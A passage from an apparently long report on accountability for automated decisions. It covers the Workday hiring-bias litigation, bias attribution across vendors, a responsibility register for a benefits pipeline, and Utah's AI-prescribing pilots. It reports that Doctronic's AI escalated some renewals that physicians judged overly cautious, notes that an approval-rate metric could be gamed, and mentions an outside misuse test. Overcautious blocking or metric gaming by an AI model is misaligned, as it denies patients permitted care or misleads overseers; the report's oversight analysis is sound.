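However, the directive covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. It does not cover purely financial losses, such as the £400 a wrongly refused claimant loses, or discrimination by itself. It would therefore not cover most of the agency's wrong refusals. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, so these claimants depend on benefit appeals and on each country's own law.

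### Workday's hiring software

The United States has no general equivalent of the AI Act, and courts there are applying older discrimination laws. In a closely watched case, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday. Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening tools and was rejected every time. He says one rejection arrived within an hour of his applying at 12:55 a.m. Workday argued that discrimination law covers employers, not the companies that sell them software.

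The judge disagreed in July 2024 and let the case continue on the theory that Workday could be the employers' agent. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) describes a hypothetical vendor that secretly designs its tool to reject everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers do not know, so they have not discriminated intentionally. If the vendor were not covered either, nobody would be liable. The judge concluded that agency law exists to close this gap, and that it makes no difference whether an employer delegates the work to a person or to software.

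The order also distinguishes software that applies an employer's criteria "in a rote way" from software that takes part in the decision. In the claims pipeline, a supplier whose policy engine compares income with £1,200 would be applying the agency's rule, while a supplier whose language model decides whether two birthday transfers are "regular support from relatives" would find it much harder to claim that it only provides a tool. This is an analogy and not a prediction, because benefit law is not employment law.

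Later rulings have mostly gone against Workday. HR Dive reports that in March 2026 the judge held that federal age-discrimination law protects job applicants, though she dismissed some other claims. In June she ruled that under California law an agent is directly liable for its own acts, whether or not its customer is liable, according to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. In July she refused to let Workday appeal mid-case. None of these rulings decided whether the software discriminated.

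Much of the remaining dispute is about evidence. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, which had to meet only a low bar at that stage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). In filings of 10 November, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of these people. It adds that applicants report the same rejections or silence from 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature as from nearly 500 that had not. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained contains no ages. The court's order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2026) records their complaint in January that Workday's evidence was late or incomplete. A hearing on whether the plaintiffs can sue as a group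 is due on 9 March 2027.

Both sides may be right about the gaps in the evidence. An applicant rejected by email cannot tell whether a recruiter, a setting the employer chose or Workday's software caused the rejection. Suing the employer may be simpler in some places. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that since October Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

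### Duty and evidence in different firms

*How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) reviews research and regulations on this problem in the hiring industry. An employer may combine one company's résumé parser with another's ranking software and add its own cut-off score. The employer generally has the legal duty not to discriminate, while the vendors have the algorithms and the records of how they built them. For example, New York City requires employers to have bias audits, but vendors can cite trade secrets and refuse to take part. Only 5% of employers posted the required reports, although some of the rest may have decided that the law did not apply to them.

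Faults that appear only in combination can also hide discrimination. Under the American four-fifths rule, a group's selection rate suggests discrimination if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate.

| Stage | Men remaining | Women remaining | Women's rate as a share of men's, at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parser | 800 | 680 | 85% |
| Ranking software | 400 | 289 | 85% |

Each vendor can truthfully report a ratio of 85%, but over the whole process 40% of men and 28.9% of women get through, a ratio of 72%.

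Sharma and Molamohammadi warn that once someone finds such discrimination, nobody can tell which part caused it. The party with the duty to correct it may be unable to do so without help from another party that has no duty to give it. Their claim that no single party could see enough to audit the whole system, even with full cooperation, seems too strong. In this example, the employer could find the 72% by comparing the people who applied with the people who got through, without looking inside either product. It would need the vendors only to learn where to make the repair.

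The review does not measure how often such cases occur. Its most useful recommendations are that vendors log their updates and keep old versions, and that employers log their settings, thresholds and manual overrides for every decision. Without both sets of records, neither party can reconstruct a rejection from the year before.

### A responsibility register

The agency can combine all this with its dependency map in a register that lists who must do what for each dependency. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* cites a paper that calls the general aim "reviewability", which means keeping suitable records of the whole process, including why the organisation chose to automate the decision.

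| Dependency | Owner | Evidence owed | Who can stop its use | Who accepts the remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income guidance | Head of benefits policy | A lawyer's yearly comparison with the statute | Head of benefits policy | Chief executive |
| System prompt | Senior policy officer | Version history, two approvals, replayed claims | Either approver | Head of benefits policy |
| Coded rules | Head of engineering | Legal source for each rule, caseworkers' test claims | Head of engineering or the senior policy officer | Head of benefits policy |
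| Language model | Service manager | Provider's notices of changes, weekly test claims | Service manager | Director of benefits |
| Provider's training labels | Contract manager | The question labellers answered, error rates by type of income | Director of benefits | Chief executive |
| Test claims | Head of evaluation | Second opinions on a sample | Head of evaluation | Director of benefits |
| Refusal review | Casework manager | Catch rate and rate of mistaken reversals | Any caseworker, for a single letter | Director of benefits |
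| Whole pipeline | Director of benefits | Estimated wrong refusals and wrong approvals | Director or duty manager | Chief executive |

The owner of each dependency is a post at the agency, even for parts the provider controls. The contract manager cannot correct the provider's labels but can ask about them, record a refusal to answer and make sure the chief executive sees it. If the owner column listed the provider, nobody at the agency would have that job.

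Like the assurance case, the register would have shown that the legal check on the income guidance was missing, and it also lists the person responsible for that check. The empty cell where the check should be recorded is more useful than a page of general principles, provided someone outside the project reads the register and asks about it.

Like the people who estimate a risk, the person who accepts it should have no stake in whether the pipeline is approved. They should accept a numerical limit for a fixed period. For example, the chief executive might accept up to 90 wrong refusals a month until 30 June, after which the agency must decide again. Caseworkers are not in the last column because they chose neither the model nor the daily target. Claimants are not there either, although they bear most of the harm and nobody has asked whether they accept it. An agency could at least consult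 their representatives before the chief executive signs.

The power to stop the pipeline is useless if the agency has nobody to take over its work. Deciding every claim by hand would take 2,500 hours a month, or about 18 caseworkers working 140 hours each. Reviewing the 1,080 refusals takes only 270 hours, so the agency may now employ two. A duty manager with two caseworkers would be reluctant to stop the pipeline. The agency could make stopping easier by building a separate off switch for each type of claim. If 400 claims a month involve a disability payment, caseworkers could decide those by hand in 100 hours while the rest went through the pipeline as usual.

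The agency should rehearse this. On an ordinary workday, someone could tell the duty manager that the model has started to ignore second jobs, then time how long it takes to find the right person, pause the affected claims and identify everyone who has already received a wrong decision.

### What contracts and insurance can transfer

Contracts can move costs and repair work from one organisation to another and give a buyer the right to see evidence. In *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, lawyers at Duane Morris advise employers to review their vendors' warranties, their own audit rights and any indemnities (promises to cover another party's losses). Sharma and Molamohammadi recommend that the contract specify who repairs training data and who repairs settings, how quickly, at whose cost, and who pays when a fault comes from the combination of the two.

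A single agency may not have the bargaining power to get these terms, but regulation can help. According to Reed and colleagues, British financial regulation requires banks that outsource important functions to make sure that the supplier discloses problems, cooperates with the regulator and allows access to its data and premises. Because every bank needed these terms, suppliers began to offer them as standard. A government could set the same requirement for all its benefits offices. But Reed and colleagues expect suppliers to resist making such promises about AI agents, whose behaviour is hard to predict.

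Limits on liability can leave the buyer with most of the loss. Suppose an unannounced update to the model adds 300 wrong approvals a month, and the agency takes two months to notice. At £400 each, the 600 payments cost £240,000. If the contract caps the provider's liability at one year's fees, or £60,000, the agency loses the other £180,000. It might try to recover the money from claimants, but that would shift the loss to people who may have filled in every form correctly.

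A contract between the agency and the provider also does not bind the claimant, who can still appeal against the agency's decision. The Workday order quotes the US Supreme Court's warning that an employer cannot avoid responsibility by delegating discriminatory programmes to "corporate shells". The Product Liability Directive prevents manufacturers from using a contract to exclude their liability to an injured person. Blycha and colleagues cite a 2024 Canadian case in which the tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In each case, the organisation may be able to recover its costs from someone else, but only after it has answered to the person it harmed.

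Insurance covers even less. It can pay compensation, legal fees and sometimes the cost of reopening old claims, but it would not normally pay the arrears, because the agency owed that money all along. Many legal systems also do not allow organisations to insure against certain fines. Some insurers have begun to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. One reason for caution is that insurers rely on most customers not having a loss at the same time. If hundreds of organisations use one model, a faulty update could produce claims from all of them in the same week.

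An insurer may ask for the same evidence that the register requires, which gives the agency another reason to collect it. The agency should keep its own copies of the logs and test results, because if the provider goes bankrupt, its indemnity may be worthless and its records may be lost.

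## A real case: AI prescribing in Utah

In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which an AI system built by the start-up Doctronic renews prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes the pilot as the first state-approved programme in the US to let an AI system legally take part in renewal decisions. The state has published its contract with Doctronic, its correspondence with critics and some early results, so outsiders can trace many of the pipeline's dependencies.

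Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive a state rule for one company if the agency regulating the field agrees. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), the law does not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the federal Food and Drug Administration signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

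### From the identity check to the pharmacy

The contract is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. A patient opens an account and proves their identity to an outside verification company. They photograph the pill bottle or an old label, and Doctronic's software reads the drug and dose and checks that the name matches the patient's. The software then looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed medicines. If the dose or schedule there differs, the case goes to a physician.

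Otherwise, the AI interviews the patient. It asks what the medicine is for, whether it is working and whether it has caused side effects. It also asks about allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and any laboratory tests that were due. It then applies clinical guidelines and either sends the renewal to the patient's pharmacy or escalates the case to a physician. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI and can refer it to one of Doctronic's physicians. Patients can also ask for a physician at any point.

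The AI can only renew existing prescriptions, for 30, 60 or 90 days, and it cannot change the dose. The medicine must be on an approved list, which originally had 192 entries and no controlled substances.

### The first 250

The agreement sets out three phases of review. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision afterwards. From then on, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

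Healthesystems describes the first phase as covering 250 patients, while Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), citing Politico, describes it as 250 prescriptions in each drug class. The signed agreement specifies patients, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* records a later change, under which each group of medicines moves to the second phase separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the Office's approval. Axios reported the per-class count in January, so Doctronic may have been working that way before the contract changed.

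The change makes the first phase much more informative. Only five of the 192 medicines are in the class that prevents blood clots. If patients had requested every medicine equally often, the first 250 renewals would have included six or seven from that class, too few to learn much about a group of drugs that can cause serious bleeding. If the Office now uses the nine classes in the original list as its groups, physicians will have to review at least 2,250 renewals before all the medicines leave the first phase.

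For the second phase, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check a 10% sample, but the agreement requires physicians to review every decision.

### What an unreviewed renewal relies on

Once physicians stop approving renewals in advance, each decision depends on the parts in this table. The agreement also requires a model judge to check every conversation, and the pharmacist may notice a problem.

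| Dependency | What must be true | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's answers | They are honest and complete | None on how often they are wrong |
| Medication records | They show the current prescription | A state review of what they leave out, but no error rate |
| Drug list | Its medicines are safe to renew without an examination | Reviews by clinicians, who had several drugs removed |
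| Escalation rules | Patients who need a physician reach one | Physicians' opinions of early decisions |
| Model | It behaves as it did under review | Agreement rates from the first five months and an outside security test |
| Benchmarks | They would reveal an unsafe system | The names of the measures, but no pass marks |
| Model judge | It notices unsafe conversations | None |

The benchmarks are the weakest part of the original agreement. It lists measures such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but does not specify how high that rate must be before the pilot can advance. One measure, the share of requests the AI approves, could improve if the AI became less careful.

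The agreement is better on records, because it requires Doctronic to log every decision point, which would help an investigator work out how a wrong renewal happened. But it does not specifically require the company to report a change of model, and the monthly figures could easily combine results from two versions.

### The 99.2% agreement rate

At the launch, Deseret News (2026) reported that Doctronic said its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time. The figure comes from the company's proposal, which is part of the agreement. The proposal cites a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth appointments, in which the AI's treatment plan agreed with the clinician's in 496 (99.2%). Both of Doctronic's chief executives are among the study's authors.

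None of this concerned renewals. In urgent care, the clinician decides how to treat a new complaint, while a renewal mainly requires checking whether anything has changed since another clinician chose the drug. A system could be good at the first task and still fail to notice that a patient's kidneys have deteriorated.

The 99.2% also seems to come from a fairly forgiving measure. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of cases, so in at least 91 of the 500 appointments the two agreed on treatment but not on the most likely diagnosis. This may be harmless, since many minor illnesses have the same treatment, but it means agreement on treatment is weak evidence of agreement on the diagnosis.

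### The call for suspension

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the pilot immediately. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, because someone has to look for side effects and new drug interactions and decide whether the medicine still works. Without these checks, a patient could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

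The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) notes that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter and replies that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. It mainly argues that the pilot was still in its first phase, so a physician reviewed every renewal and care already met the usual standard.

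This was a reasonable answer to the demand for an immediate halt, but it does not address the board's main objection, which applies most strongly once the physician stops approving renewals in advance. The state promised to advance the pilot only after "consistent safety" in the first phase, but whether that is enough depends on what the reviewing physicians can see.

The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) supported the board in May. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine specialists, urged the board to press for strong safeguards.

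### The memorandum on health records

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy addressed missing information in its *Policy Memorandum* of 6 May 2026. A dispensing record shows which medicines a patient collected, but it does not reliably show blood tests, blood pressure, new diagnoses, a recent pregnancy or a hospital doctor's decision to stop a drug. The Office acknowledged that such information matters most in managing chronic disease, which is what Doctronic's system is for.

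The Office considered three options: requiring Doctronic to obtain the patient's health record or arrange a free appointment with a clinician before renewing anything; requiring it to recommend one of these and record why a patient declined; or leaving the rules as they were. It chose the second, reasoning that a strict requirement would exclude many people without a regular doctor, who make up about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate. It also pointed out that other renewals often rely on limited information. Utah pharmacists, for instance, can already give an emergency refill without contacting the prescriber.

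The comparison with pharmacists is only partly convincing, as the Office conceded, because a pharmacist may know the patient and can talk to them in person. Drug Topics (2026) reported the argument that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure, whereas Doctronic's AI cannot.

The more serious problem is with the Office's other argument, that health records would add little safety because the drug list already excludes medicines that need routine laboratory tests. The list includes the diabetes drug metformin, which the memorandum itself cites as an example of a drug for which kidney tests are relevant. The list also includes the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel and the diuretic chlorthalidone, for which the memorandum proposes requiring recent laboratory results.

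Those extra requirements may improve safety more than the general recommendation about records. Before each renewal of the three blood thinners, the AI would have to ask about bleeding, recent use of interacting drugs and planned procedures, and a yes to any of these would send the case to a physician. Patients would also have to see a physician at about 90 days. The memorandum proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and the Office has since removed it along with butalbital, a headache medicine.

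### Results so far

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated the risk in each disagreement between its AI and a physician, and rated none worse than "minor-to-moderate". An outside team that tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, though the Office judged that safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The Office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

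In May, the state published results from the first five months. According to Fierce Healthcare, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of them considered the renewal appropriate. The AI escalated the other 28% for reasons such as complications and the need for new laboratory work (ACDIS, *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations*). Physicians judged 69% of the escalations appropriate and the rest overly cautious. For every 1,000 requests, these percentages work out as follows.

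| AI's decision | Physicians' opinion | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First physician agreed | 655 |
| Renew | Only the second physician agreed | 43 |
| Renew | Neither agreed without more information | 22 |
| Escalate | Escalation was appropriate | 193 |
| Escalate | Escalation was overly cautious | 87 |

If a physician's approval had not been required, the AI would have sent all 720 renewals it recommended to a pharmacy. These would have included 65 that at least one of two physicians wanted to look into further, 22 of which both did. Many of them would have turned out to be fine, so these numbers are not an estimate of how many patients would have been harmed.

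The 97% figure is biased somewhat upward because it includes second opinions only on cases the first physician had questioned. Those opinions could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, although the state has started an independent evaluation. Most importantly, the published summary does not give the number of cases, so nobody can calculate a margin of error.

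*Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical board, reports that physicians agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with one another. This suggests that the AI interprets a file much as a physician would. But the physicians judged the information the AI had gathered, so the comparison cannot show what patients left out.

### What error-free reviews would establish

Suppose physicians review 250 renewals and find no errors. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the error rate is 3/250, or 1.2%. With 1,250 error-free renewals, it falls to 3/1,250, or 0.24%. If the system handled 10,000 renewals a month, the first bound would allow up to 120 wrong renewals a month and the second up to 24.

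If an error means a renewal that neither physician would approve as it stood, the early results include errors. At a rate of 3%, 250 recommended renewals would include seven or eight such errors, which would put the upper bound on the error rate between 5% and 6%. The state could reasonably define an error more narrowly, for example as a renewal likely to cause harm, but it would need to choose the definition before looking at the cases.

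Even a perfect score could hide a common-cause failure. If a patient forgets to mention that a hospital doctor stopped one of their medicines, the AI may approve the renewal, and a physician reading the same interview may agree. If such omissions make 1% of renewals wrong, physicians could review 1,250 renewals, approve about 12 wrong ones and report no errors. To find these errors, the independent evaluators could obtain full health records for a random sample of consenting patients and compare them with the interviews. A few hundred such comparisons would probably be more useful than another thousand reviews of the AI's own notes.

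The count can also overstate the amount of independent evidence. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many people come back almost immediately to renew a second or third medicine. If 250 prescriptions came from 125 patients, and a patient's omission made all of that patient's renewals wrong, the bound would be 3/125, or 2.4%. The original threshold of 250 patients was stricter than the new one in this respect.

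The bounds also assume that the system stays the same. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals after physicians found some of its escalations overly cautious. That could help the patients whose requests are escalated unnecessarily, 87 in every 1,000, but renewals reviewed before the change would be evidence about the earlier, more cautious system.

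Finally, reviewers see a decision soon after the AI makes it, while harm from an unsuitable drug can take months to appear. Doctronic must report adverse outcomes it learns of, but a patient who is hospitalized may have no reason to tell the company that renewed the prescription.

### The staged review at Nolla Health

In October 2026, Utah approved several more pilots and brought in outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). One pilot lets an AI from Nolla Health diagnose mild acne and issue a first prescription for it. No clinician has already chosen the treatment, so this AI has more to decide than Doctronic's does. However, the medicines are much less dangerous, because the AI can prescribe only low-risk treatments that patients apply to the skin. Fixed rules, known as hard stops, also block or escalate cases in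 which the patient is under 18, is pregnant or has severe acne.

According to the Office's published answers, two independent physicians must approve every Nolla prescription in the first stage. The company can apply to move on only when physicians and the AI have agreed at least 95% of the time and the AI has missed no hard stops across hundreds of cases. In the next stage, physicians review prescriptions weekly, after the AI has issued them, and in the last stage they check at least 10% a month. The Office does not specify how many hundreds of cases are required. The upper bound on the AI's rate of missed hard stops would be 1.5% if it missed none in 200 cases, and about 0.3% if it missed none in 900.

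The 95% threshold is a clear improvement on Doctronic's benchmarks, which had no numerical targets, but whether a system meets it can depend on how the state defines agreement. Doctronic's early results would fall short, at 91%, if only the first physician's opinion counted, but would pass, at 97%, if either physician's approval were enough. Requiring both physicians to approve each Nolla prescription is stricter, but both may rely on the same answers from the patient. If a patient does not know or does not say that she is pregnant, the hard stop for pregnancy will not be triggered, and the physicians may have no way to notice.

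The Nolla pilot also has a better plan for failure. If there is a severe adverse event or critical system failure, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's rules for pilots of this type require the company to report it within 24 hours and physicians to go back to reviewing every prescription. That review depends on Nolla having enough physicians available at short notice. The original Doctronic agreement requires the company only to report such events and sets no deadline of its own. The Office can end either pilot at any time.

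### Who answers for a wrong renewal

A patient harmed by one of Doctronic's renewals can still sue the company, because the agreement waives only certain state enforcement and leaves patients' legal remedies intact. Doctronic must also cover the state's losses from any claims that result from the pilot. If the company breaks the agreement, the Office can cancel it and the state can enforce the usual rules again.

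The physician's position is less clear. A licensed physician's name appears on every renewal, and the Office says that this keeps an accountable practitioner behind each one and that licensing standards for these professionals are "untouched". That is hard to reconcile with the agreement, in which the state promises not to enforce several rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a Doctronic clinician who relied on the AI, was only the named prescriber and had no direct contact with the patient. A patient might be able to sue a physician whom the state has agreed not to discipline for the same renewal. In the later phases, that physician may never have seen the case, which is close to the situation Elish called a moral crumple zone.

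Doctronic's terms of service made matters worse. The version the Office reviewed for its May memorandum stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Office proposed deleting the first clause and exempting the pilot from the cap, and the state later listed clearer liability terms among its changes. The state dealt with the problem earlier for Nolla. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) prohibits user terms that limit Nolla's liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output, and requires the company to submit its terms for review before launch.

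The signed Doctronic agreement has no insurance clause. The Office now says companies in these pilots must either carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure themselves, but its published answers give no minimum amount. A company that insures itself pays claims from its own funds, so a badly injured patient's compensation could depend on whether a start-up is still solvent.

The agreement also does not specify how Doctronic, the named physician, the pharmacist and any outside supplier would divide the cost of a mistake. A court could decide this under ordinary liability law, but only for patients who discover that something went wrong. If physicians find that the AI has been misreading the dose on one type of label, the agreement does not expressly require Doctronic to search its past renewals for the same error and contact everyone affected. The company's logs should make such a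 search possible, so the state could add this duty at little cost.
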